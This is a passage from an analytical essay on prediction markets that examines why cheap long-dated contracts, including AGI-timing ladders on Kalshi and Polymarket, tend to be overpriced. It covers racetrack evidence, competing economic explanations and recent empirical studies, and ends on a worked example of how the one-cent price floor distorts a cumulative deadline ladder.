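One objection to the four-year calculation is that a trader who buys NO doesn't have to hold it for four years and can sell as soon as its price rises. Suppose YES on an event with a 2% probability trades at 16 cents, and a trader expects it to fall to 5 cents within three months. The trader can buy NO for 84 cents and expect to sell it for 95, a 13% return, so the 2031 deadline hardly matters. Prices near the top of the range should therefore be rare whenever traders expect a quick correction.

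The objection is much weaker for contracts that are already cheap. If YES falls from 3 cents to 2 in three months, the NO holder gains 1 cent on 97, or only about 4% a year. The gap between bid and ask can easily wipe out that gain, and Dubach found that this gap is especially wide for low-probability contracts on Polymarket. If the price stays at 3 cents, selling early only recovers the stake. Kalshi's *Portfolio* warns customers that they may not be able to sell their positions at the displayed value.

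A trader who sells a NO contract early also has to find a buyer to take it over, and that buyer wants a return for the remaining years, so the price has to be low enough to provide one. The price may also fall if many holders want cash at the same time, as they did in Kentucky. A trader who bought NO there at 99.7 cents and sold on election day got about 98.5 cents. That loss of about 1.2 cents was four times the most they could have gained by waiting.

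If early exit were easy, price differences between exchanges should also be small. When one exchange sells YES at 40 cents and another sells NO on the same event at 57, buying both costs 97 cents and pays $1 whatever happens. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched contracts across ten exchanges from 2018 to 2025 and found that prices for equivalent contracts differed by 2–4% on average, after trading costs.

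Gebele and Matthes attribute these differences to money that stays locked up until resolution, because a trader can't cancel a YES contract on one exchange against a NO contract on another. That can't be the whole explanation for short contracts, since 3% in a month is an excellent return. Traders may also worry that similar contracts will resolve differently. For example, Kalshi ​uses a weather station in Central Park for New York City's highest temperature, while Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport.

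### When the exchange might not pay

Someone who buys NO at 97 cents stands to gain 3 cents but could lose up to 97 if the exchange collapses, freezes withdrawals or rules incorrectly. Over several years, even a small chance of this can outweigh the gain. The emergencies listed in Kalshi's rulebook include failures to clear trades, payment failures and government actions that may threaten a contract's settlement. Gebele and Matthes note that a US regulator, the CFTC, took enforcement action against Polymarket in January 2022 and that August withdrew the letter under which PredictIt operated.

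The risk that an exchange fails raises the price sellers demand, while the risk that it wrongly pays YES also raises the price buyers will pay. For example, if an event on Kalshi has a 2% chance of happening, with four years left and a net cost of waiting of 0.5% a year, the price can be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.9 cents. If there is also a 1% chance that the exchange fails and pays nobody, sellers will accept no less than 4.9 cents, while the most a buyer would pay barely changes. If there is instead a 1% chance that the exchange pays YES by mistake, buyers gain what sellers lose, and the range becomes 2.9 to 4.9 cents.

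Neyman thinks a wrong ruling on the return of Jesus Christ is much less likely than 3%, because Polymarket would overrule it to protect its reputation. One commenter was less confident, and pointed to a contract on a Ukraine minerals deal that paid YES although there had been no deal. AGI contracts leave more room for dispute than contracts on the Second Coming. On Kalshi's OpenAI ladder, whose rules don't define AGI, a trader who is sure that OpenAI won't build it by the deadline could still lose 97 cents because of an ambiguous sentence in a press release.

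## Why are longshots overpriced?

The costs of selling explain how an inflated price can last, but not why anyone pays it. Economists have studied that question mainly at racetracks, where bets on unlikely winners return less per dollar than bets on favorites. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) reviews seven explanations. Some depend on how racetracks and bookmakers take bets, so they wouldn't apply to an exchange such as Kalshi or Polymarket.

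### The evidence from racetracks

Most of the early data come from betting pools, also called pari-mutuel betting. The track collects all the bets on a race, keeps a cut, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner. If people bet $1,000 and the track keeps 10%, $900 is left. A horse that attracted $100 of the bets pays $9 per dollar if it wins, a profit of $8, or odds of 8/1. The bets themselves determine the odds, and a horse's share of the money, here $100 of $1,000, or 10%, works as an implied probability.

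In *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (1949), the psychologist Richard Griffith grouped horses from 1947 races by their odds and checked how often each group won. The odds were close to right overall, but bettors overrated horses with less than about a 16% chance of winning and underrated the others. The crossover point was similar, at 18%, in races from August 1934, when bettors had much less money. In 1977 the economist Mukhtar Ali reported the same pattern in 20,247 harness races in *Probability and Utility Estimates for Racetrack Bettors*. Richard Thaler and William Ziemba brought the bias to a wider audience in 1988, in a column on findings that standard economics had trouble explaining.

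*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) uses the largest early dataset, 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. The middle column of the table converts the odds into the price of a contract that pays $1.

| Bet | Equivalent price | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| The favorite in every race | Varies | −5.5% |
| Horses at 4/1 to 9/1 | 10¢ to 20¢ | About −18% |
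| A horse picked at random | Varies | −23% |
| Horses at 100/1 or longer | 1¢ or less | About −61% |

Part of every loss is the track's cut, which was between 15% and 22% in the races in the sample. Bettors at 4/1 to 9/1 lost roughly that much, so the odds on those horses were about right. Bettors at 100/1 lost 61%, which is far more than the cut. If the track keeps 18%, a horse at 100/1 has attracted about 0.8% of the money, but a 61% loss means that such horses win only about 0.4% of the time. Bettors therefore overestimated the horse's chances by a factor of about two, an error of less than half a percentage point.

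Snowberg and Wolfers found similar curves in Australia and in Britain, where bookmakers set the odds. Their larger dataset did not support two older claims. Thaler and Ziemba had suggested that bets on extreme favorites make money, and several small studies had found that the bias gets worse in the last race of the day, when losing bettors try to win their money back.

Kelly Busche and Christopher Hall found no favorite-longshot bias in 2,653 Hong Kong races, and Busche later found none in another 2,690 races there and 1,738 in Japan. These results are hard to reconcile with any explanation that relies on a universal quirk of human psychology.

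### A taste for risk, or misjudged chances?

Perhaps people who bet on longshots know the odds are bad and enjoy the risk. If two horses offered the same average return, such bettors would all prefer the one with the bigger payout. Their bets would shorten its odds until the favorite's better average return made up for its smaller payout. *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (2012) notes that Ali and an earlier economist, Martin Weitzman, both estimated how much a typical racetrack bettor values different sums of money, and that both estimates implied a love of risk.

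Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, doubts that longshots are overpriced because bettors love risk. He notes that people who bet also buy insurance, and that anyone who simply loved risk could bet on coin tosses with friends and avoid the track's cut. He also doubts that people knowingly accept losses as large as those on extreme longshots. Thaler and Ziemba offered a milder version of the risk-loving explanation, in which bettors pay extra for the bragging rights of picking an unlikely winner.

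The alternative is that people misjudge small probabilities. Economists often describe this with a weighting function, which converts the true probability p into the one people act on. Snowberg and Wolfers fit a version by the economist Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a)

With a = 1, people judge probabilities correctly. When a is lower, they overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. The racetrack data gave a = 0.928.

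For an event with a 2% chance, the negative logarithm of 0.02 is 3.912, and raising that to the power 0.928 gives 3.546. The exponential of −3.546 is 0.029, so people treat a 2% chance as 2.9% and would pay up to 2.9 cents for YES.

The price on an exchange also depends on what sellers will accept. The same function turns the 98% chance that the event doesn't happen into 97.4%, and someone who would pay 97.4 cents for NO would also sell YES at 2.6 cents. If all traders misjudged probabilities this way, the contract would trade between 2.6 and 2.9 cents, which is 0.6 to 0.9 cents too high. The result is sensitive to a. With a = 0.8, the value Ottaviani and Sørensen use to illustrate the curve, a buyer would pay up to 5.1 cents.

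Simple bets on the winner aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because either a taste for risk or a weighting function can reproduce any curve of returns. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore fitted both models to simple bets and used them to predict the prices of compound bets. An exacta pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order, a quinella if the bettor names the first two in either order, and a trifecta if the bettor names the first three in the right order.

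Exactas on a 4/1 horse and a 9/1 horse can help test whether misjudgment or love of risk causes the bias. Simple bets on either horse lose about 18%, so bettors seem to judge both equally well. If misjudgment causes the bias, the exacta should return about the same whichever horse the bettor picks to come first. If bettors love risk, they should accept a lower return on the exacta with longer odds, which has the 9/1 horse first.

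The misjudgment model did better:

| Bet | Average error, taste for risk | Average error, misjudgment | How often misjudgment was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

Snowberg and Wolfers also used the payouts on exactas and quinellas to predict which of the first two finishers had won. The misjudgment model's predictions correlated positively with the results, while the risk model's correlated negatively.

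However, the misjudgment model fits better than the risk model only if bettors judge a compound bet in stages, first the chance that one horse wins and then the chance that another comes second. If they misjudge the combined chance in a single step, the misjudgment model makes the same wrong predictions as the risk model. Neither model fits well at very long odds, which are closest to those of a contract costing a cent or two.

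The choice between the two explanations matters less to a forecaster than to an economist, since both imply that longshots are overpriced. Both also suggest that some people are especially prone to buying longshots and lose more as a result. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for such people on Polymarket. Some accounts kept buying cheap contracts month after month, but they lost about as much per dollar as other buyers of cheap contracts. A small group of unusually bad bettors is therefore unlikely to be causing the bias there.

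### What if traders simply disagree?

Whelan prefers an explanation from Ali's 1977 paper, which assumes only that bettors disagree and have limited budgets. It doesn't require anyone to love risk or to misjudge small probabilities in general.

Suppose 1,000 traders each have $1 to bet on an event with a 2% chance. Their estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 4%, so the middle estimate is right. If YES cost 2 cents, half would want to buy and half to sell. The buyers could afford 25,000 contracts, but the sellers would have to put up 98 cents per contract, so they could supply only about 510.

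The price has to rise to about 3.8 cents before the two sides match. At that price, only 38 traders still think YES is worth buying, and the other 962 have just enough money to sell to them. The price reflects the views of the most optimistic 4% of traders, and it is nearly twice the true probability.

Ali was writing about pools, but Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the result holds in any competitive market where each trader can lose only a limited amount, so it applies to an order book. Manski's calculation makes the same assumption about budgets. It implies that when a contract trades at 3 cents, the traders' average belief could be anywhere from 0.09% to 5.9%.

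This explanation assumes that the middle estimate is correct, but if the optimists are right, the price could be accurate or even too low. It also assumes that traders stake their whole budget however small the expected gain. In Whelan's 2023 model of trading fees, where traders dislike risk and limit their bets accordingly, disagreement alone doesn't distort the price. According to Snowberg and Wolfers, Ali's and Manski's theories predict the same prices for compound bets as a taste for risk does if bettors judge each compound bet by its overall chance of winning. In that case, Snowberg and Wolfers' results also count against disagreement as an explanation.

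### Bettors with private information

Ottaviani and Sørensen attribute the bias to bettors who each know something about the horses and bet at the last minute. Suppose casual bettors put $500 on each of two horses. Informed bettors then add $1,000, and because their information is usually right, $750 of it goes on the horse that will win. That horse ends up with $1,250 of the $2,000, an implied probability of 62.5%.

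In this example the horse with more money always wins, so its true probability is 100%. Anyone who saw the final totals before betting closed could profit by backing that horse, but the totals appear only afterward. The favorite is therefore too cheap and the longshot too expensive, even though each informed bettor used their information sensibly. *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* stresses that this explanation depends on bettors not knowing the final odds. On an exchange, traders see the current price and can trade again after it moves, so this cause of the bias should be much weaker there.

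The economist Hyun Song Shin considered private information from the bookmaker's point of view. Some customers may already know which horse will win, and a bookmaker who offers long odds loses a lot to them. Shin's bookmaker protects himself by shortening the odds, most of all on longshots. In the simplified version that Ottaviani and Sørensen present, the bookmaker charges

price = √(q / (1 − z))

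where q is the horse's chance and z is insiders' share of the bettors' money. With q at 2% and z at 2%, a contract paying $1 costs 14.3 cents. That looks like a very strong effect of insiders, but with no insiders at all the formula still gives 14.1 cents. Nearly all of the markup comes from the other assumptions, which are that the bookmaker has no competitors and that ordinary customers' estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

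Competition between bookmakers would lower the price to q/(1 − z), or 2.04 cents. The markup would then be the same proportion for every horse, and the favorite-longshot bias would disappear. Anyone can offer to sell on Kalshi or Polymarket, so this version of Shin's model can't explain much of the bias there. *Parimutuel versus Fixed-Odds Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2005) finds a bias even with competing bookmakers if insiders have only partial information. A trader who offers to sell YES on an AGI contract at 3 cents is in a similar position to those bookmakers, because the buyer could be an employee who has heard about a planned announcement.

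The bias is often larger with bookmakers than in pools, which supports Shin's idea, but differences in how odds are set could also explain this. According to *Bookmaker and pari-mutuel Betting*, bookmakers offer only certain odds, and the spacing of those odds creates a favorite-longshot bias, while the rounding rules in pools have the opposite effect. Whelan's explanation is that competing bookmakers who dislike risk will produce the bias when their customers disagree.

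### Too few sellers

The remaining explanations assume that some people overpay for longshots and address why better-informed traders don't correct the price. In 1953 Rufus Isaacs pointed out that a large bettor in a pool worsens his own odds. Suppose other people have bet $50 on each of two horses, and one bettor knows that the first has a 75% chance. If the track takes no cut, he maximizes his expected profit by betting about $37 on that horse, which raises its implied probability to only 63%. Betting more would lower the payout on every dollar he has already bet. This explanation applies poorly to an exchange, where a later trade doesn't change the price of an earlier one.

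The track's cut has a closer counterpart on an exchange, the return a seller gives up while waiting to be paid. William Hurley and Lawrence McDonough argued in 1995 that informed bettors stop backing a favorite once the track's cut uses up their expected profit. If the favorite in a two-horse race has a 98% chance of winning and the track keeps 14.5%, they stop when its implied probability reaches 83.8%. That leaves the longshot with an implied probability of 16.2%, although its true chance is 2%. The same formula, with the lost return in place of the track's cut, gives the lowest price a seller on an exchange will accept. For an event four years away with a 2% chance, that price is 16.2 cents if the seller could earn 4% a year elsewhere.

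Selling a longshot ties up much more money than buying one. If enthusiasts spend $300 on an AGI contract at 3 cents, sellers must put up $9,700 to match them. A few small buyers can therefore keep the price up if informed traders are scarce or have better uses for their money.

Dubach attributes the wide spreads on Polymarket's cheapest contracts to such a shortage. The half-spread on these contracts is 650 to 900 basis points, compared with about 200 for contracts near 50 cents. These figures make sense only as percentages of the midpoint, because the gap between bid and ask on a 3-cent contract can't be 13 cents or more. The half-spread would then be about 0.2 to 0.3 cents on a 3-cent contract and about 1 cent on a 50-cent contract, so cheap contracts have wider spreads relative to their price but narrower ones in cents.

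Dubach's spreads are measured as a share of price, which weakens the case for a shortage of sellers. On a contract at 0.7 cents, a gap of a single 0.1-cent tick is already about 1,400 basis points, which is within his range of 1,300 to 1,800 for the full spread. He also found wider spreads on low-priced contracts than on high-priced ones, but this would happen even if the gap in cents were the same at both ends, since a given gap is a much larger share of 5 cents than of 95.

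His other data give only limited evidence of a shortage of market makers. The typical market had the equivalent of about 32 equally active makers, though a tenth of markets had about 8 or fewer. The spread shows how far the midpoint can drift from the true probability before someone can profit from correcting it, but a wide spread doesn't by itself show that the midpoint is too high.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested the idea more directly. In some groups of Polymarket contracts, only one outcome can happen, so a trader can use the same collateral to sell several. If sellers' lack of cash kept longshots expensive, buyers of longshots would have lost less in those groups, but they didn't. They also lost money in markets with no reported fees. These results count against the simplest version of the explanation, though they don't rule out that sellers are reluctant to wait for years.

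### What to expect when the deadline is years away

Unlike horse races, AGI contracts can have deadlines that are years away, and few traders know much about when a company will announce AGI. How these differences affect the bias depends on which explanation is correct.

A probability weighting function doesn't depend on the deadline, so people who treat 2% as 2.9% should do so whether the deadline is next month or in 2031. But a long wait would keep the error from being corrected, because it gives unbiased traders less reason to sell. Traders also can't learn from experience with an event that happens at most once, though it isn't clear how much experience would help, since the bias at racetracks has lasted for decades.

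Buyers who enjoy risk would probably pay less for a distant contract, since a bet that takes four years to settle isn't very exciting. Buyers who plan to resell the contract might not mind the wait.

Disagreement should matter more for distant and unfamiliar events, because there is less evidence to bring estimates together. In one family of beliefs that Ottaviani and Sørensen use, half the traders can put the chance below 2% while the average estimate is 15%. If everyone stakes the same amount, the price is then about 23 cents. Researchers can check the median estimate against thousands of results for horses, but they can't do that for AGI, so a price of 23 cents would show that traders disagree strongly but not that the price is wrong.

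If few traders are informed, the price can reflect little private information. Qiu and Qiu (2026) note in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* that in Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory, even the direction of the bias depends on the balance between information and noise. The theory therefore gives no strong reason to expect overpriced longshots in a market where most trades are guesses.

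Sellers' fear of insiders should be greatest shortly before a possible announcement. An OpenAI employee may know what the company will say next month, but not what it will say in four years. This fear would raise the price of a rung about to expire more than the price of a distant one. A shortage of sellers should instead raise the prices of distant rungs most, because traders who sell YES on those wait longest for their money.

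## How large is the bias on Kalshi and Polymarket, and does it grow with time to resolution?

To correct the price of a cheap AGI contract, a forecaster needs to know how large the bias is in percentage points. Economists have recently measured it on Kalshi and Polymarket by comparing the prices of hundreds of thousands of contracts with how often they paid out. Buyers of cheap contracts often lose a large share of their money, but the prices of those contracts are off by less than two percentage points on average. Most of this evidence comes from contracts bought days or weeks before they resolved, whereas AGI contracts can run for years.

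### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, collected trades from Kalshi's launch in 2021 until April 2025. They kept 46,282 contracts that stayed open for at least a day and had at least $1,000 of trading. For each one they recorded the last price before closing and, where possible, prices at 24-hour intervals going back ten days. Counting both the YES and NO sides of each trade, they had 313,972 prices, about a third of them 10 cents or less.

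People who paid 10 cents or less for a contract lost over 60% of their money on average, including fees. Losses shrank as prices rose, and contracts above 50 cents made small profits. Takers lost about 31% on the average contract, while makers, who hold out for better prices and at the time paid no fees, lost about 10%. But makers lost money on cheap contracts too, so takers' impatience can't fully explain the bias. The bias appeared at every level of trading volume. It looked somewhat weaker in 2025 than in 2024, perhaps because Kalshi's users had become more sophisticated.

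A 60% loss on a 3-cent contract is only 1.8 cents. To estimate the error in cents, Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the profits on YES contracts before fees:

average profit in cents = −1.736 + 0.034 × price in cents

At 5 cents, the line gives a loss of about 1.6 cents, so such contracts pay out about 3.4% of the time. At 95 cents, it gives a profit of about 1.5 cents, which is also the loss to someone who takes the other side by buying NO for 5 cents. If AGI contracts behaved like the rest of Kalshi's, a cheap YES on the first rung and a cheap NO on the last rung would therefore be overpriced by similar amounts. The line can't be right below about 1.7 cents, where it implies a negative probability.

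Some of this error probably comes from the price floor. Kalshi's lowest price was 1 cent throughout the period, and nearly 30% of the YES prices came from the last trade before closing, when many contracts are effectively decided. A contract with almost no chance of paying still cost 1 cent, and its buyers lost nearly everything. These losses pull down the average return for all contracts up to 10 cents. Kalshi has since introduced finer price steps on some contracts, so its lowest prices may now be more accurate.

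Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce the losses in a model where traders disagree and also lean toward 50%. If the true probability is π, the average belief in the model is

π + β(0.5 − π)

Values of β between 0.06 and 0.12 fit the data best. Makers lose money on cheap contracts, whereas with β at zero they would earn their highest returns on them. Bürgi and colleagues call the bias modest, but with their preferred β of 0.09, the average trader would put a 2% event at 6.3% and an impossible event at 4.5%. Kalshi contracts can trade at 1 or 2 cents, so a forecaster shouldn't use this formula to turn prices that low into probabilities.

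### Cheap contracts on Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe had a much larger sample, 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They treated each trade as a purchase and worked out what it would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had held the contract until it resolved. Purchases below 10 cents made up 18% of the total but only 1.2% of the money spent. The average return on them depends heavily on how one does the averaging:

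| Method | Return below 10¢ | 95% interval | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all purchases | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 points |
| Give each contract equal weight | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 points |
| Give each event equal weight | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 points |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as an election with one contract for each candidate. Pooling gives the most weight to events where people spent the most on longshots, and those events had unusually low returns. Weighting each contract equally gives more weight to events with many contracts, which also tended to have low returns. When each event counts once, neither kind of event gets extra weight, and longshots make money.

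The typical Polymarket event has little in common with AGI, so an average across events may be a poor guide to a single AGI ladder. Sports and crypto account for 87% of the contracts with longshot purchases. Sports longshots made money under both of the study's main methods, pooling purchases and weighting contracts equally. Political longshots lost 46% with pooling and 16% with equal weighting.

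Technology contracts are probably the closest match to AGI date markets. Longshots in this category lost 20.7% when each contract was weighted equally, with an interval from 5.6% to 35.7%, and 18.9% when pooled, though that interval includes zero. The similarity of the two estimates is somewhat reassuring, but only 3,656 technology contracts had resolved, 0.6% of the total, and none of them can have run for more than three and a half years.

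The interval on the pooled loss for the whole site is wide largely because of the cheapest purchases, where one surprise winner can pay at least 100 times its price. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe left out purchases at 2 cents or less, the pooled loss was 23.8%, with an interval from 12.8% to 34.7%. A 3-cent AGI contract falls within the remaining price range, and a 23.8% loss on it would be about 0.7 cents.

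As on Kalshi, accepting a seller's price was costly. With each contract weighted equally, buyers who did so lost 31.2%, while those who posted an offer and waited lost 3.5%. The pooled losses were much closer, at 22.2% and 17.6%. Part of the difference between the two groups is the bid-ask spread, which a forecaster can avoid by using the midpoint.

Fees and collateral rules don't account for the losses either:

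| Type of market | Return, pooled | Return, equal weight per contract |
|---|---|---|
| No reported fee | −20.8% | −5.2% |
| Reported fee | +10.0% | −13.0% |
| No shared collateral | −9.8% | −5.9% |
| Shared collateral | −25.8% | −7.8% |

Losses were larger in markets where traders could use the same collateral to sell several outcomes. Those markets covered different events from the others, so the comparison doesn't show that sharing collateral makes the bias worse. An AGI ladder with successive deadlines belongs in the group without shared collateral, because an announcement next year would make every contract with a later deadline pay as well.

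### Small errors, large losses

Polymarket's longshot buyers paid 1.17 cents per contract on average and lost 19.3% of that, or 0.23 cents, so their contracts paid out about 0.94% of the time. The percentage loss matters to a bettor, but someone who wants a distribution over AGI dates needs the probability error, which is how often contracts pay out minus their average price. Correcting for that error would lower the chance of AGI next year by 0.23 percentage points, which would hardly change anyone's forecast.

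The average return and the average probability error can have opposite signs when each contract has equal weight. Suppose half of all cheap contracts cost 1 cent and never pay, while the other half cost 8 cents and pay 11% of the time. The 1-cent contracts lose 100% and the 8-cent ones gain 37.5%, so someone who spent the same amount on each would lose about 31%. But the probability errors are −1 and +3 points, so on average the contracts pay 1 point more often than their prices imply. A forecaster who saw only the −31% might lower the probabilities of early AGI dates when the average price was already too low.

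Expensive contracts give a larger estimate of the error. On Polymarket, purchases at 90 cents or more paid out 0.82 percentage points more often than their prices implied when all purchases were pooled, and 0.27 points more often when each contract was weighted equally. If YES is 0.82 points too cheap, NO on the same contract is 0.82 points too expensive. The pooled estimates for cheap and expensive contracts differ because people bought different contracts in different quantities at each end of the price range. Polymarket's estimates range from cheap contracts being about 0.2 points underpriced to about 0.8 points overpriced. Kalshi's estimate of 1.6 points is higher, but it includes the effect of the one-cent floor.

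The largest errors are not at the cheap end at all. With equal weight on each contract, Polymarket buyers lost the most per dollar at 20 to 25 cents. In percentage points, the worst prices were closer to the middle:

- Contracts at 35 to 40 cents paid 5.9 points less often than their prices implied.
- Contracts at 60 to 65 cents paid 7.3 points more often.
- Below 10 cents, no price band was off by more than about half a point.

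If AGI contracts followed the same pattern, a first rung at 35 cents would be mispriced by roughly ten times as much as one at 3 cents. Misjudgment of small probabilities doesn't easily explain this pattern, and a forecaster can't assume that contracts in the middle of a ladder are accurate just because they aren't longshots.

### Does the bias grow with time?

The bias on Kalshi hardly changes in the last ten days before a contract closes. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a separate line for each day, and for a 5-cent contract these lines give a loss of about 1.8 cents on the closing day and 1.5 cents ten days earlier.

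*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) reported the first large test on longer contracts. It used 512,612 transactions from 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. The markets lasted 205 days on average and 649 at most. Page and Clemen drew ten transactions at random from each group of related markets to stop a few popular elections from dominating the results.

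Contracts at 20 cents paid 15.3% of the time, and contracts at 80 cents paid 87.4%. In political markets the errors were about twice as large, and 20-cent contracts paid 10.9% of the time. Page and Clemen also found a stronger bias in prices from more than 100 days before expiration than in later prices, as their theory of discounting predicts.

The theory predicts the strongest distortion near zero and $1, but the actual bias faded there. Page and Clemen suggest that the few people still trading long-dated contracts at such prices may enjoy gambling or want to send a message through the price. This result also warrants caution because their method smooths over 10 cents on either side of each price, so the estimate for a 3-cent contract includes trades at up to 13 cents.

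More recent data also show a bias that grows with time, at least on average. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to December 2025. Le describes the relation between a price p and the frequency q with which contracts at that price pay as

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

If a is zero and b is one, prices equal probabilities. When b is higher, prices are too close to 50%, so longshots cost too much and favorites too little. Averaged across Kalshi's categories and trade sizes, b rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month before closing. If a is zero and b is 1.32, a 10-cent price corresponds to a 5.2% chance. The price is off by nearly 5 points, far more than the errors Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found below 10 cents.

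The categories differ a good deal. The last column of the table shows what a 10-cent price would mean more than a month before closing, again with a at zero:

| Category on Kalshi | b, 12 to 24 hours before closing | b, over a month before | Probability at 10¢, over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.73 | 2.2% |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.74 | 2.1% |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.37 | 4.7% |
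| Crypto | 1.01 | 1.36 | 4.8% |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.20 | 6.7% |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 0.96 | 10.8% |

So a 10-cent contract could imply a probability from about 2% to 11%, depending on the category, and Le has no category for technology. An AGI contract might resemble politics, where people hold strong and opposing views, or entertainment, where some contracts also depend on an announcement. Le estimates that about half of the variation in these slopes is statistical noise, because trades on the same event all win or lose together. The study also excludes prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, which a forecaster most needs for the tails.

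*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) looks further ahead, including at Polymarket contracts with more than 180 days left. Its sample consists of contracts in which one side stayed at 90 cents or higher for seven days in a row. Across all prices in that sample, the typical gap between price and payout frequency was 5.6 points in the last 30 days before resolution, 7.7 points at 120 to 180 days, and 7.0 points beyond 180 days, so it was larger at long horizons but did not grow steadily.

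For prices of 90 cents or more, Gebele and Matthes found that underpricing increased by about 0.017 points per day of time to resolution, or 6 points over a year. This would make the cheap side of the same contracts 6 points more overpriced. They then corrected the prices for the cost of waiting, which they estimated from how close to $1 the most expensive contracts got at each horizon. Those prices implied average returns of 3% to 7% a year. The correction removed 48% to 88% of the increase, which is good evidence that locked-up money causes much of the long-horizon bias at high prices and, by implication, in the cheap contracts on the other side.

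The 6-point figure is probably too high. Gebele and Matthes excluded contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, so their sample contains too few favorites that lost. A contract with a year left has more time to reverse than one with a week left, so the exclusion could create some of the apparent growth in the bias. The trend also can't be extended to a four-year contract, because it would imply a 24-point error on a contract whose cheap side costs at most 10 cents.

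Gebele and Matthes also found that near-certain contracts stay closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket at most horizons. Kalshi pays interest on open positions, which should have this effect, but the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and topics. For contracts that pay no interest, the theoretical model in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) predicts that a contract on an event with a 5% chance in two years would trade at about 11 cents.

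Other results from Polymarket are less clear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated longshot returns for purchases made shortly before a contract's scheduled closing date:

| Time until scheduled close | Pooled | Equal weight per contract | Equal weight per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 day | −10.9% | −13.1% | −0.9% |
| Up to 7 days | −15.1% | −7.5% | +3.1% |
| Up to 30 days | −29.9% | +2.4% | +12.1% |

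As the window widens, the pooled loss nearly triples, but the losses under the other two methods turn into gains. Whether the bias grows with time therefore also depends on the weighting method.

Qiu and Qiu followed prices in 2,189 Polymarket events on daily high temperatures in ten cities, a day or two ahead. Two days before the daily peak, contracts at 10 cents or less were overpriced by about 0.9 points. The error faded as the peak approached, and three to nine hours before it these contracts were slightly underpriced. Contracts between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 points six hours before the peak, whereas the usual bias makes favorites too cheap.

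The longshot error was too small to exploit. Qiu and Qiu simulated 11,924 bets against cheap temperature contracts in July 2026, made 30 to 48 hours ahead. These bets won 97.8% of the time but still lost 0.13% before fees. The pattern also has little to do with the cost of waiting, because it develops over only two days. It more likely reflects how traders respond to new weather forecasts, and an AGI announcement has no equivalent stream of forecasts.

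### The missing long-dated contracts

Researchers can compare a price with an outcome only after the contract resolves. Kalshi opened in 2021, so a four-year contract bought in its first months would not have resolved until 2025. The Polymarket data begin in November 2022. The first deadline in Kalshi's OpenAI ladder is at the start of 2027, after these datasets end. Bürgi and colleagues look no more than ten days ahead, and Le puts everything more than a month from resolution into one group, so a contract with five weeks left counts the same as one with three years left.

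The long-dated contracts that do appear in the data may also be unrepresentative, because contracts like those on AGI can resolve YES early but can resolve NO only at the deadline. Suppose people buy 100 unrelated contracts like this in 2025 at 3 cents each, all with 2031 deadlines, and two eventually pay. If one pays in 2026, a dataset of contracts resolved by the end of that year contains that winner and none of the 98 losers. Longshots would appear to return over 3,000%, even though buyers as a group will lose a third of their money.

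In one check, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only contracts due to close at least 90 days before their data ended, which leaves out early winners with later deadlines. The pooled longshot loss rose from 19.3% to 24.4%, as one would expect if early winners had made longshots look better than they were. But with each contract weighted equally, the longshot return rose from −6.3% to +30.7%. The restriction isn't a clean test, because it also drops most purchases from early 2026, when resolved longshots did badly. Unresolved contracts account for 9.5% of the money spent in technology, compared with 5% across the whole site.

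More years of data will help only slowly, because long-dated events are rare. Page and Clemen note that only six US presidential elections had taken place since the first modern prediction market opened in 1988. To tell whether 3-cent contracts pay 3% or 2% of the time, a researcher needs roughly 800 of them with independent outcomes. Daily prices don't add much, since a contract that trades for a year supplies 365 prices but only one outcome. The contracts in an AGI ladder aren't independent because they all depend on the same announcement, so a finished ladder would add little more than a single observation.

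## How do these effects change the shape of a date distribution?

Most errors in the prices of cheap contracts are a few cents or less, but a date distribution combines many prices, so the errors can cancel or add up, depending on whether the ladder is cumulative or made of ranges. They also affect some summaries of the distribution more than others. Invented ladders make the arithmetic easy to follow because their true probabilities are known and can be compared with the prices.

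### Price floors in a cumulative ladder

Suppose a ladder has four yearly deadlines and a one-cent tick, and a forecaster reads each probability from the ask:

| Deadline | True chance by then | Ask | True chance in that year | Implied chance in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 0.1% | 1¢ | 0.1% | 1% |
| End of year 2 | 0.3% | 1¢ | 0.2% | 0% |
| End of year 3 | 0.6% | 1¢ | 0.3% | 0% |
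| End of year 4 | 2% | 2¢ | 1.4% | 1% |

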